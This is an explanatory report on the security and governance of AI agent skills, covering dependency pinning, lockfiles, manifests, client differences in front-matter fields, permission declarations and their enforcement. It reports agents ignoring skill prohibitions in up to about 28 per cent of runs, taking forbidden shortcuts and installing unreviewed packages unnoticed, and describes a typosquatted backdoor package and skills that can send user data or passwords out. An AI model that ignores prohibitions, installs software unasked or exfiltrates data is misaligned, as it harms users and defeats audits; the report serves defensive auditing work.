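The first accepts any release and the second any release from 2.2 onwards, including future ones. The third pins the version. The fourth also pins the content, because the installer compares the downloaded file with the hash and stops if they differ. OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, recommends the fourth form for every nested dependency. Once a single hash is present, Python's standard installer, pip, refuses any package without one, so csv-report's author would also have to list `numpy`, `python-dateutil` and `six` with their hashes.

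Very few skills that declare dependencies fix the version of every one. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub, another registry, in July and August 2026. Of the 2,871 that declare a dependency, 2,830 had at least one without a fixed version. "Declare" apparently covers references anywhere in the folder, since 2,871 is 45.5 per cent of the skills scanned, far more than the 1.40 per cent with a dependency field.

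The test is demanding, as a skill with nineteen pinned packages and one unpinned package fails it. Pandey and colleagues also left out the most popular skills and those that nobody uses, and several of them work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner. Even so, only 41 skills passed, so only a very large error would change the conclusion that few skills pass.

In 75 skills, a dependency came from a host that the scanner classified as prone to takeover. Anyone who took over such a host could decide what users download from it.

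Pinning a dependency doesn't protect users if the skill names the wrong package. OWASP cites a skill for summarising YouTube videos that imported a package called `yutube-dl-core`, with the first "o" missing, which installed a backdoor. Pinning that package to a hash would have given every user the same backdoor. The scanner that Pandey and colleagues used wouldn't have flagged the name either, because it checks that a package exists, and a lookalike registered by an attacker passes that check.

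### Lockfiles for skills

A lockfile records the exact version of every dependency installed, including indirect ones, so that another user can install the same set. Package managers such as npm write one automatically. According to Mintlify, a team can keep Vercel's lockfile with its project. That file identifies the installed skills, but not the packages an agent installs when following their instructions.

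Without a lockfile, the same `csv-report` can end up with different versions of the skills it depends on. According to GitHub's manual page *gh skill install*, if no version is specified, the command installs the repository's latest tagged release or, if there is none, the newest state of its main branch. Two colleagues who install `house-style` a week apart may therefore get different instructions.

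Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, a preprint by a single researcher, describes a fuller lockfile and a tool, SkillFortify, that writes it. The tool starts from a graph of the available skills, their versions, what each version needs, which versions conflict, and what access each version requires. It then searches for a set of versions that meets four conditions:

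- The set has at most one version of each skill.
- Everything that a chosen version depends on is also in the set.
- No two chosen versions conflict.
- No chosen version needs access that the user's policy forbids.

Suppose `csv-report` 1.2 needs `house-style` 2.0 or later, and versions 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 of `house-style` are available. Version 1.9 is too old, and version 2.1 reads stored passwords, which the policy forbids, so the tool chooses 2.0. If 2.0 didn't exist, the tool would report that no acceptable installation is possible and list the conflicting conditions.

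It saves the result as a lockfile

L = (I, H, M)

where I is the set of chosen skills and versions, H gives the content hash of each, and M records how the tool made the choice, including the access policy and the date. At installation, the tool hashes each skill again and compares the result with H.

Bhardwaj proves that the search finds an acceptable set whenever one exists, and calls such a set a "secure installation". The term is too strong, because a skill with permission to use the network can satisfy all four conditions and still send a user's files to a stranger.

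There is little evidence that SkillFortify works on real skills. Bhardwaj measured its speed on artificial graphs with random dependencies, where it resolved 1,000 skills in about 27 milliseconds. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, but the search needs version numbers and dependency lists, and most skills supply neither. SkillFortify could in principle take this input from an analyser such as SkillDepAnalyzer, but any errors in the analyser's output would carry over.

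SkillFortify's scanner also missed all eight test skills with dependency confusion, an attack in which a malicious package takes the name of one the user already trusts. It caught four of the eight with misspelt names. Bhardwaj explains that detecting either attack requires a list of genuine packages to compare against, which a scan of local files doesn't have. A lockfile would record the malicious package just as it would a genuine one.

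In the formal definition, every node of the graph is a skill, so `pandas` would still need a package lockfile of its own.

### Typed dependency manifests

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if authors listed their dependencies in a standard place. Jia and colleagues recommend that registries require a typed manifest, with separate fields for skills, packages and services and a source and version for each entry. For csv-report it might look like this, though no client is obliged to read it:

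```yaml
skillDependencies:
  - name: house-style
    source: northfield-data/skills
    version: "2.0"
packageDependencies:
  - name: pandas
    source: PyPI
    version: "2.2.3"
serviceDependencies:
  - name: column-code page
    source: public web page
    version: unknown
```

A program needs the types because it has to treat each type of entry differently. It can fetch `house-style` and read its manifest in turn, look up `pandas` in a database of known flaws, and ask the user whether the agent may contact the web page. The source also identifies which `house-style` the author meant.

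Jia and colleagues suggest a further field for skills that refer to each other. It would name the whole group, so that an installer can stop if a required member is missing or incompatible. They also propose an audit command, modelled on one in npm, that would follow the full graph and report vulnerable dependencies. When somebody finds a flaw in a skill, such a command can trace the links backwards to every skill that relies on it.

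A manifest is still an author's claim. csv-report's author could forget to add a package after changing the script, and a malicious author would leave out whatever might cause alarm. But a claim in a fixed format is much easier to check than one written in prose. An auditor can compare the manifest with what SkillDepAnalyzer finds in the folder and ask about every difference. Neither the manifest nor the tool will list an address that a script builds only while it runs.

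### Services without versions

The `unknown` in the last line of that manifest is deliberate. A user can keep a copy of a package and compare hashes because a package is a file, but a remote service runs on someone else's computer, and its operator can replace the program without changing the address. Even if csv-report's author wrote "version 3" there, the user couldn't request version 3 after the operator moved to version 4, unless the operator kept both running.

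Some MCP servers avoid the problem because users install them as packages, run them locally, and can pin them like any other package. For example, `postmark-mcp` was distributed through npm.

Auditors need to do more than pin the program. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that the names, descriptions and parameters of a server's tools also influence what an agent decides to do, and proposes an inventory that records them. For a remote server, this record would let an auditor notice that the operator had reworded a tool's description, but not that the code behind an unchanged description had changed.

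Web pages have the same weakness when an agent reads them for guidance. OWASP notes that integrity checks on a skill's code can neither pin nor verify documentation stored elsewhere. csv-report's author can easily avoid this by saving the column codes as a file in the `references/` folder, where the folder hash covers them, but the codes will then go out of date unless somebody updates the file. A service that supplies live data, such as exchange rates or mailbox contents, can't be moved into the folder.

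## Compatibility: the same skill in another client or with another model

A skill can behave differently in another client or with another model, even when every file and package is pinned. The free-text `compatibility` field comes closest to covering this in the front matter. The Agent Skills specification includes "Designed for Claude Code (or similar products)" among its sample values. A program can't reliably check an entry like this because the specification gives no test for which products are similar.

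The entry in csv-report is "Requires Python 3.12+". Compatibility can mean at least three things, and this line covers only part of the first:

- The software that the skill needs is on the machine.
- The client acts on the front matter as the author expected.
- The model follows the instructions as the author intended.

### Whether the software is present

A program can check whether a skill's prerequisites are installed once it has identified them. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works out the prerequisites from the skill's text and runs a quick lookup for each, such as `pip show` for a Python package. If something is missing, the tool writes a script that installs it before the skill starts.

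Without such a check, the agent discovers the problem during the run. When Chen and colleagues removed a required library from two tasks, two Qwen models succeeded in only 33 to 67 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded every time, but its output was 56 to 69 per cent longer because it had to diagnose the fault and install the package itself. Opus's runs may worry an auditor more, because the user gets a correct result and may not notice that the agent has installed something nobody reviewed.

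### How clients read the same front matter

Claude Code accepts the `compatibility` field but doesn't act on it, according to *Extend Claude with skills*, Anthropic's documentation for the client as of November 2026. OpenCode, an open-source client, does the same. The table compares these two with Codex and with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Its entries come from the makers' documentation, from May 2026 for Codex and Cursor and September 2026 for OpenCode.

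| Field | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | Cursor |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| `compatibility` | Accepted, no effect | Not mentioned | Accepted, no effect | Listed as environment requirements |
| `allowed-tools` | Skips confirmation for the listed tools | Not mentioned | Not listed | Not listed |
| `disable-model-invocation` | Model can't start the skill on its own | Not mentioned; a separate file has a similar setting | Hides the skill from the model | Agent won't apply the skill on its own |

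OpenAI's documentation for Codex mentions only `name` and `description` as front-matter fields, which leaves some doubt about whether Codex reads any others. AgentOps, a third party that converts skills for Codex, claims in its *Codex Skill API Contract* that Codex ignores all other fields.

The last row matters most to an auditor. `disable-model-invocation` stops the model from starting a skill on its own. It isn't one of the specification's six fields, but several clients support it. It suits a skill that deploys software to customers, which should start only when a person asks for it. If the model tries to start such a skill, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the steps some other way. Codex has a similar setting in `agents/openai.yaml`, but the model may start the skill unless the author turns that off.

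Suppose an auditor approved the deployment skill in Claude Code because only a person could start it. That approval doesn't carry over to Codex unless the folder also contains the right `openai.yaml`. Comparing folder hashes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the files are identical in both clients.

Ignoring a field that restricts the agent is usually worse than ignoring one that grants it permission. A client that ignores `allowed-tools` will probably just ask the user for confirmation more often. A client that ignores `disable-model-invocation` leaves the agent freer than the author intended, and the user may get no warning. Claude Code ignores unknown fields without showing an error, so a misspelt restriction has no effect. Uploading the same file to claude.ai, Anthropic's web application, fails with an error, which is less convenient but safer.

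Agent Skills guidance is for clients to refuse a skill if they can't parse its front matter, but Claude Code loads the skill with no fields set. One formatting mistake could therefore remove a restriction that anyone reading the file can see.

Updating a client can also change what a field does. In January 2026, OpenCode recognised five fields and ignored all others, including `disable-model-invocation`. The July documentation for its second version didn't list that field, but by September it did. In June, Anthropic described the `allowed-tools` grant as lasting while a skill was active, but according to the November documentation, it ends at the user's next message. Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK*, from May, states that the field has no effect when developers run skills through the company's library for building agents.

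Even the folder a skill is stored in may affect whether its settings work. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user says `disable-model-invocation` works in `.cursor/skills/` but fails in `.agents/skills/`. This is a single report, but an auditor can test it in a few minutes.

Differences between clients also affect the instructions below the front matter. Claude Code runs shell commands written in a special form and inserts their output into the instructions before the model reads them. This doesn't work in claude.ai's chat, so someone who tried the skill only there would not have seen the commands run.

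### Taking csv-report to Codex

A colleague now wants to use the approved copy of csv-report in Codex. Claude Code looks for a project's skills in `.claude/skills/` and Codex looks in `.agents/skills/`, so the colleague copies the folder across. The copy has the same hash as the original, but `house-style`, which it calls, is still in `.claude/skills/`. If the project has a different skill called `house-style` in `.agents/skills/`, the agent may call that one instead. When two skills share a name, Claude Code chooses an organisation's copy over the user's and the user's over the project's, while Codex may list both.

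The line "Requires Python 3.12+" had no effect in Claude Code and probably has none in Codex. `Read` and `Bash` in the `allowed-tools` line are Claude Code's names for its tools, so the colleague should expect Codex's own permission settings to apply.

The biggest difference may come from the instruction to consult the public web page for unfamiliar column codes, which both clients pass on unchanged. The author left the model to judge which codes are unfamiliar. One model might recognise `GDP_PC` and never open the page, while another might look up every heading in the file. With the version the author edited in May, the agent also submits three sample rows to the page, so the choice of model could determine whether a user's data leaves the machine.

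### Why the text doesn't fix the behaviour

The script `report.py` normally does the same thing each time if it has the same input and packages. The results of the instructions around it are less predictable because the model has to interpret them, choose the order of some steps and decide what to do when one fails. Models also usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so two runs with the same model can proceed differently.

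Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, say that a skill produces a distribution of behaviours, whereas an ordinary program has a fixed output. They also assert that a skill written for one client doesn't transfer to another, but present no measurements. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a case study in customer support, claims instead that the same skill "runs unchanged on any capable harness", where "harness" means client.

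These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a skill can load in every client without edits and still produce different results. The customer-support skill also relies less on the model than csv-report does. Fixed scripts load each case and fetch the help articles, and another script keeps the format the same with every model by rejecting any answer that isn't in the required format. The model still writes the answer.

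The rest of the user's setup also affects how a skill works. Clients load standing instructions and sometimes notes from earlier sessions, which the model reads along with the skill. Codex also limits its opening list of skills to about 2 per cent of the text the model can take in at once. If a user installs many skills, Codex shortens their descriptions and may leave some off the list. The model may then overlook csv-report because the user installed unrelated skills.

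### How much results vary

Chen and colleagues tested skills with eight models in three clients, running each of 118 tasks on five different inputs, with and without a skill. Skills lowered the score on 15 per cent of tasks overall, ranging from 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-30B. These percentages are shares of tasks and do not measure how far the scores fell.

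*SkillsBench* covers 87 tasks in 18 combinations of model and client. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillBuffBench* that skills chosen by people raised the average *SkillsBench* score by 16.6 percentage points but lowered scores on 13 tasks, which is also 15 per cent. This result isn't fully independent of Chen and colleagues' result, because they took some of their tasks from *SkillsBench*.

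Some of Chen and colleagues' cases show how a skill can fail. In one, a skill for making slides recommends PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library. A small model, devstral-small, treated the library as a command-line program and kept running commands that didn't work. Without the skill, the model used a Python library and scored 95 out of 100.

In another case, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 on a scheduling task in a minimal client and 0 in OpenCode, with the same skill. OpenCode adds long descriptions of its tools to the model's input, and the gap came from one small formatting error that left the model's output unreadable. Across all tasks, each model's average scores in OpenCode and OpenClaw, the third client, differed by at most 13 points.

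Chen and colleagues' tool rewrites each skill for the particular model and client. This reduced the share of tasks on which skills made performance worse from 15 to 4.5 per cent. But the model then reads the rewritten skill instead of the text the auditor approved, and the tool may rewrite it again after repeated failures.

High scores on tasks don't show that the agent followed the skill. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, examined this more directly, with 79 published skills, 177 tasks and eight models, each in both Claude Code and Codex. As in normal use, the agent had to open the skill itself. The researchers then scored each run as

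SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

where g is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it didn't, C is the weighted share of required steps it carried out, and B the weighted share of prohibitions it respected. An agent that opened the skill, followed 60 per cent of the steps and respected 70 per cent of the prohibitions would score 0.42 + 0.21 = 0.63.

| Model | Client | Opened the skill | Steps followed once open | Prohibitions respected once open | Average SU |
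| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| GLM-5.1 | Codex | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Claude Code | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
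| Qwen3.6-Max | Codex | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest in Claude Code, but in Codex, its maker's client, it followed fewer of the steps and scored below Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.1 opened the right skill in a third of runs in Claude Code and in more than two thirds in Codex. If a company put its safety checks in a skill, GLM-5.1 in Claude Code might not read them in most runs.

No combination complied with more than about 72 per cent of the prohibitions after opening the skill, so an instruction such as "never upload the user's data" is weak protection in any of these clients.

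These scores probably understate how well agents follow ordinary skills, because Han and colleagues chose tasks with tempting forbidden shortcuts and counted only requirements that a strong model wouldn't meet without the skill. Small differences between scores also call for caution because the published averages don't all match the formula. For example, GLM-5.1's average in Claude Code is given as 0.27 but should be about 0.21. Newer models may do better, and Dong and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

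Test results also depend on how the agent is given the skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), which covers 19 models, told the agent that the relevant skills were installed. This is a sensible way to measure whether a skill's content helps, but it hides most of the failures Han and colleagues found, in which the agent did not open the skill. The study also ran Claude Code and Codex only with their makers' own models, so a difference between the two clients' results could come from either the client or the model.

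### A record of tested compatibility

A dated test result would be more useful to an auditor than "Designed for Claude Code". Dong and colleagues haven't published any results yet, but their published test design shows what such a record needs. For every run, they record the exact client version and keep the model version fixed. They also record hashes of the inputs and tool versions, and log the agent's actions and network requests. In their main tests, each run starts in a new workspace with memory switched off, so the agent can't learn from an earlier attempt. They repeat each test three times.

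For csv-report, a record along these lines might look like this, with invented values:

```yaml
skill: csv-report
folderHash: 91f3e0…
date: 2026-11-10
client: Claude Code 2.1.305
model: Claude Opus 5.5
software: Python 3.12, pandas 2.2.3
memory: off
tests: 10 CSV files, 3 runs each
result: 28 of 30 reports passed
network: column-code page opened in 11 runs
```

The record has to be stored outside the skill's folder because it contains the skill's hash, which would change if the record were added. A registry could publish the record beside the skill, signed by whoever ran the tests. Registries may not currently have a place for it. Google Cloud's agent registry, for example, stores `compatibility` as a plain string, so its users get the author's claim but no test result.

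Anyone with the same client, model and files could repeat the tests, but the record wouldn't guarantee that the next run will succeed. A skill that fails in one run out of five still has a 51 per cent chance of passing three in a row (0.8³ = 0.512). A skill that fails in one run out of ten has about a 4 per cent chance of passing thirty in a row, so thirty straight passes would make a failure rate that high unlikely, but only for files like those in the test. The tests would need repeating after an update to the client or the model.

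A pass also covers only what the tests check. If the tests had checked only the finished reports, the May version of csv-report could have passed all 30 runs while sending sample rows to the web page.

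## Permissions that skills declare, and how far they match the contents

An auditor who wants to know what csv-report may do will probably look first at the last line of its front matter, `allowed-tools: Read Bash(python:*)`. This line lists what the agent may do without asking the user. It doesn't forbid anything, so it isn't a complete list of what the skill is permitted to use, although it looks like one.

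### What allowed-tools does

The specification describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run" and leaves the details to each client. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the field "does not restrict which tools are available: every tool remains callable." The list in csv-report doesn't include file editing, so if the skill's instructions have the agent edit a file, Claude Code applies the user's ordinary permission settings, as it would without the list. *Harnessing Agent Skills* found the same kind of pre-approval in GitHub Copilot CLI.

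The name `allowed-tools` can be misread as a restriction. Smithery's *claude permissions*, a published skill about configuring Claude Code, says that skills can "restrict tool access" with this field. Its example skill, `safe-reader`, lists three tools for reading and searching files. Installing `safe-reader` wouldn't prevent file changes, because the agent could still write to a file if the user or the user's settings allowed it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis, also describes the field as naming the tools that a skill "may invoke".

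Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that does restrict the agent by removing the listed tools until the user's next message. It doesn't protect against a malicious author, who can leave it out. To block a tool for every skill, users have to add a deny rule to their own settings.

When a skill is stored in a project's folder, its pre-approvals take effect only after the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the folder. Anthropic advises reading a project's skills before accepting, because a skill can give itself broad access.

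Many users would not have seen the prompts that `allowed-tools` removes anyway. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and a classifier handles most permission prompts in that mode. An auditor therefore can't assume that a person sees each command that a skill leaves out of `allowed-tools`.

### What the line in csv-report permits

The table shows what csv-report's two entries mean in Claude Code for a user who approves actions by hand and has no permission rules of their own.

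| What the agent does | Covered by the list? | Does the user get a prompt? |
| - | - | - |
| Runs `python scripts/report.py` | Yes | No |
| Runs `pip install pandas` | No | Yes |
| Runs `python -m pip install pandas` | Yes | No |
| Opens the column-code page with the client's web tool | No | Yes |
| Fetches the same page with a Python program | Yes | No |
| Runs a Python program that sends a password file to a stranger | Yes | No |

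The commands in the second and third rows install the same package, but only the second produces a prompt, because the third begins with `python` and the entry covers any command that does.

The `allowed-tools` field couldn't have described csv-report's access precisely in any case. It takes the names of tools, and the specification provides no way to state in it that a skill reads a particular password or contacts a particular website.

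A narrower entry is possible in Claude Code, which lets a skill refer to its own folder:

```yaml
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python ${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/report.py *)
```

This would pre-approve the one script that csv-report needs to run. An auditor who has read `report.py` and recorded its hash would know which program runs without a prompt, though not what `pandas` does once the script loads it. Anthropic's documentation uses this pattern in an example that draws a chart. A later example, which also runs a single bundled script, pre-approves `Bash(python3 *)`, so authors who copy from the documentation may use either pattern.

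Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked for broad pre-approvals in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. They counted a pre-approval as broad if it covered a shell, a programming language such as Python, or another program that can run arbitrary code. Of the 511 repositories that were skill collections, 19 (3.7 per cent) had broad pre-approvals. The other 2,660 combine several kinds of agent configuration, and of those that contained any skills, 101 (5.1 per cent) had them. The repositories aren't a random sample, because the search favoured projects that advertise their agent tools.

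Whether an entry is broad can depend on the client. Kapner and colleagues first counted entries for `find`, a file-search program that can also launch other programs, as broad. They later read in Claude Code's documentation that an entry of this kind doesn't pre-approve launching programs or deleting files, so they withdrew 62 findings. The second program they had written to check their scanner contained the same mistake.

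### How many skills declare anything

Most skills have no `allowed-tools` line. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41,662 skills, some from skills.sh and the rest from ordinary software projects on GitHub. Its percentages appear to cover the 29,450 skills that concern software engineering. The table compares them with figures from Pandey and colleagues' study of SkillsMP and ClawHub and from K-Dense's curated research library.

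| Source of the skills | Measured by | Skills | With `allowed-tools` |
| - | - | - | - |
| skills.sh | Gao and colleagues | 13,206 | 14.95% |
| Software projects on GitHub | Gao and colleagues | 16,244 | 12.47% |
| SkillsMP | Pandey and colleagues | 3,865 | 9.9% |
| ClawHub | Pandey and colleagues | 2,196 | 17.7% |
| K-Dense library | Kassis and colleagues | 163 | 61% |

Although the researchers chose their skills in different ways, the first four figures are close enough to suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of published skills use the field. The field's absence doesn't show what access a skill has. Kassis and colleagues note that the 63 skills in their library without it may still need tools.

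Of the 100 skills in the library that have the line, 94 list a shell and 92 list file writing. Kassis and colleagues read these entries as describing what the skills need from a client. That is a natural use of the line, but in Claude Code each entry also removes a permission prompt. An author who lists everything a skill needs therefore gives the user the fewest chances to object.

### Comparing declarations with contents

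Pandey and colleagues compared what skills declare with what their folders contain. They drew 3,947 listings from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub. The listings came from 2,392 publishers in total. Within each registry, they sampled from popularity bands based on GitHub stars for SkillsMP and downloads for ClawHub. The results can't be read as rates for either registry, partly because some publishers contributed far more listings than others, with the largest contributing 266.

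A language model then read every file in each folder and listed the capabilities it found evidence for, such as running commands or reading credentials. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 5,791 listings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the remaining 518. The models produced 70 different free-form labels, which the researchers merged into eleven groups.

| Capability | Share of listings with evidence of it |
| - | - |
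| Running shell commands | about 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Reading credentials | 13% |

These are things a skill's contents could lead an agent to do. They aren't signs of malice, and a skill for deploying software may need all five. A skill with access to both credentials and the network deserves more attention, because it could send a user's passwords elsewhere. The models found this combination in 397 listings, few enough for a registry to review by hand.

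Of the 6,309 listings, 6,061 had front matter that a program could read, and 770 of those (12.7 per cent) had an `allowed-tools` list. For these 770, the researchers compared the capabilities that the list covers with those that the model found in the folder. The comparison includes only five kinds of capability that `allowed-tools` can express, so it leaves out credentials and environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. A skill understates its contents if the model found a capability that the list doesn't cover, and overstates them if the list covers a capability that the model didn't find, so a skill can do both.

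| Result | Listings | Share of the 770 |
| - | - | - |
| Understates only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstates only | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

The first and third rows together show that 457 listings, or 59 per cent, understate what the folder can do. The missing permissions were mostly for shell commands and network access. The most common overstatement was file reading, which authors often listed when the model found no sign that the skill needed it.

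csv-report would probably count as understating. Its list covers reading files and running commands, while its instructions also send the agent to a web page. Yet the table of prompts above shows that pre-approving Python already lets the agent reach that page without asking. The entry is vague about network access but generous in granting it, and a comparison of categories captures only the vagueness.

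An author can understate a skill's contents without being careless or deceitful, though the word suggests otherwise. For example, an author might leave `Bash` off the list because they want users to confirm every shell command. The skill then runs commands it doesn't list, although the author has used the field correctly and cautiously. The 59 per cent is therefore better read as evidence that an auditor can't use `allowed-tools` as an inventory of what a skill can do, not as a rate of false statements.

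Pandey and colleagues point out that an omission leaves the user's prompts in place. But overstatement removes prompts for tools that the skill doesn't seem to need, and it affected 304 of the 770 listings.

On ClawHub, 88 per cent of permission lists understated what the skill contained, against 31 per cent on SkillsMP, even though skill authors on ClawHub used the field nearly twice as often. The study doesn't establish why. The registries were sampled by different measures of popularity, and a publisher who fills in the field the same way across many skills could shift either figure. But the comparison does rule out judging a registry by how many of its skills have the field filled in.

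### Why phone apps had the opposite problem

Researchers had made the same comparison for Android apps, browser extensions and skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. In all three, developers mostly asked for more access than they needed, according to Pandey and colleagues, who attribute the difference to enforcement.

An Android app that tries to use the camera without declaring the permission will fail, so the developer notices in testing and adds it. An unnecessary permission causes no failure, so nothing prompts the developer to remove it, and unnecessary permissions accumulate over time.

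If a skill's author forgets to list a tool, the agent can still use it. At worst the user has to click on a prompt, and in a client that doesn't support the field, nobody notices the omission. Authors therefore have little reason to complete the list. They still ask for too much permission to read files, which is easy to name, so the old pattern of over-requesting has only partly reversed.

An honest author can also leave out a permission by mistake. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill that fetches and summarises web pages. The skill declares network access to one domain and permission to read its cache folder, but an automatic analysis of the script shows that it also writes to the cache. The person running the skill can add the missing permission or have the script rewritten. In a system that enforced the declaration, the first test would have exposed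 the mistake, because the script must write to the cache before there is anything to read.

### How much depends on the model's judgement

The 59 per cent figure depends on a language model's classification of what each folder could do, which may have been wrong. An accurate permission list would seem to understate the contents if the model reported a capability that wasn't there, and to overstate them if it missed one.

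Pandey and colleagues don't report an error rate for this step. They rescanned 89 listings and got the same verdict on whether a skill was malicious 84 per cent of the time. They also read 140 apparently harmless listings in full and found no missed threats. Neither check measures errors in this step. Nobody outside the project has evaluated the scanner, and its prompts are secret. Pandey and colleagues call the counts for rare capabilities "indicative only".

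The finding that 12.7 per cent of listings declare any permissions doesn't depend on the model, because a program can check for the field. The finding that listings understate their permissions more often than they overstate them is less certain. If all 304 cases of overstatement are correct, about a third of the 457 cases of understatement would have to be wrong for the two to be equal. An error rate that high is possible and can't be ruled out without a check by hand. The sandbox runs offer limited support for the finding. Of the 91 listings that declared permissions and used a comparable capability in the sandbox, 54 used one they hadn't declared.

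A scan that didn't use a language model found a similar gap. For *We scanned 17,000 Claude Code skills. 39% run shell commands*, skil-lock searched 17,065 skills for literal commands in scripts and code-formatted passages. It found them in 6,615 skills, but only 690 of the 17,065 listed `Bash` in `allowed-tools`, so at most about one in ten of the skills with commands listed it.

This method misses commands that a skill describes in ordinary prose or builds while running, and it presumably counts some that appear only as examples. The skil-lock project also has an interest in the result, because it builds a tool for recording skills' capabilities. It used the first 500 results of a GitHub search instead of a random sample. Still, shell commands are common in skills and few authors list them, and the gap is so wide that these problems are unlikely to close it.

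### Proposals for fuller declarations

Pandey and colleagues list four proposals from the specification's repository for better fields to declare credentials, capabilities, environment variables and required permissions. All four were still open on 28 August 2026, although a maintainer had locked discussion of the required permissions proposal in March.

Other projects have designed their own vocabularies. *SKILL.md format specification with native Agent UI dashboard support*, by the developer kovtcharov, proposes entries such as `filesystem:read` and `network:write` for GAIA, AMD's agent software. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed permission manifest, modelled on Android's. Each entry names a capability and specifies whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. It can also include conditions, such as restricting the skill to files in the current project.

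Pan and colleagues tested their vocabulary on 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, covering all 63 of the registry's categories. It had a term for 99.93 per cent of the files, websites and other protected things that the skills used. This is good evidence that the vocabulary is broad enough, but it doesn't show that skill authors would use it accurately.

In an invented notation, a fuller declaration for csv-report might read:

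```yaml
permissions:
  run: scripts/report.py
  readFiles: CSV files in the project
  writeFiles: reports/
  fetchFrom: column-code page, PyPI
  sendTo: none
  credentials: none
```

In May, the author changed the skill so that it submitted sample rows to the column-code page. The website stayed the same, so a single `network` line would still have been correct. With separate lines for fetching and sending, `sendTo: none` became false, and a reviewer could have noticed that it conflicted with the instructions. Pan and colleagues' vocabulary also distinguishes retrieving web content from submitting data.

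A registry can reward authors for filling in such fields, but its scoring can favor inaccurate declarations. Tank, a registry tool with documentation hosted on Mintlify, scores skills out of ten. It gives one point for declaring any permissions, and two more if the declared permissions cover everything its scanner finds in the code. An author can earn all three points by declaring every permission. A skill of plain writing advice, which needs no permissions, loses a point for truthfully declaring none. A check for unnecessary entries would catch excess declarations, but it would also raise more false alarms when the scanner misses something.

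Declarations can also change after the user has read them. Some skill formats have a `requires.env` field for the secrets a skill needs. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), when an update adds a secret to this field, installers commonly apply it without asking the user again. The user would have to compare the old and new declarations to notice the change.

Pandey and colleagues suggest replacing the author's description of a skill with a list of capabilities that a registry or an independent assessor derives from the folder, supports with evidence for each capability, and signs for that exact version. They haven't built this. The list would include any errors made by the model or scanner that produced it, but an auditor would at least know who had made it and could check the evidence against the files.

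## Turning a declaration into an enforced limit

A permission list protects users only if a program blocks anything the list leaves out. The same is true of a company's own rules. A company could record once, in a skill's metadata, who may run the skill, what each run must log and which data-protection rules apply, and have every client enforce these requirements. Staff wouldn't have to remember the rules or repeat them to each agent. This is the best argument for governance metadata, because it would then control the agent as well as inform the auditor.

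### Rules that travel with the skill

In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026), who works at Yahoo, sets out a scheme of this kind for software companies. It extends the skill format to seven parts: intent, procedure, tools, metadata, governance constraints, links to skills that may come next, and validators. A validator is a script inside the skill that checks the agent's work against the company's standards without needing a person's approval. The more of a task they cover, the more the agent may do on its own.

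In csv-report, a validator script might reject any finished report that contains customers' names. That would be an enforced limit only if the client always ran the script and stopped when the check failed.

Yahoo has deployed 87 skills built on this scheme, and 67 of its engineers answered an anonymous survey about them. They reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week and rated their experience of the work more highly. But the survey didn't test whether the governance rules ever stopped a forbidden action.

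The scheme also works better for a company that writes its own skills than for one that installs them from a public registry. If a stranger wrote the skill, the rules would come from the person they are supposed to restrict. The client then needs its own rules and a way to compare the skill's requests with them.

### How SkillGuard applies a manifest

Pan and colleagues designed their permission vocabulary for SkillGuard, a system that enforces a skill's declared permissions while the skill runs. SkillGuard uses hooks, which are commands that a client runs at fixed moments, such as just before the agent uses a tool, so it works in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI without changes to those clients.

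1. Each skill comes with its permission manifest of allow, refuse and ask entries, some of them with constraints.
2. When a session starts, SkillGuard loads the default permissions for the user's workspace. It adds the manifest's entries when the agent loads the skill, and later any permissions that the user grants.
3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the client's name for the tool into a capability. `Read` in Claude Code becomes "read a file", for example. Only this translation differs between clients.
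4. SkillGuard looks for an entry that covers the capability and whose constraints fit the call. If the entry says to ask, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. An approval for the session keeps the entry's constraints, so permission to write in one folder doesn't extend to others.
5. If no entry fits, the default is to refuse.
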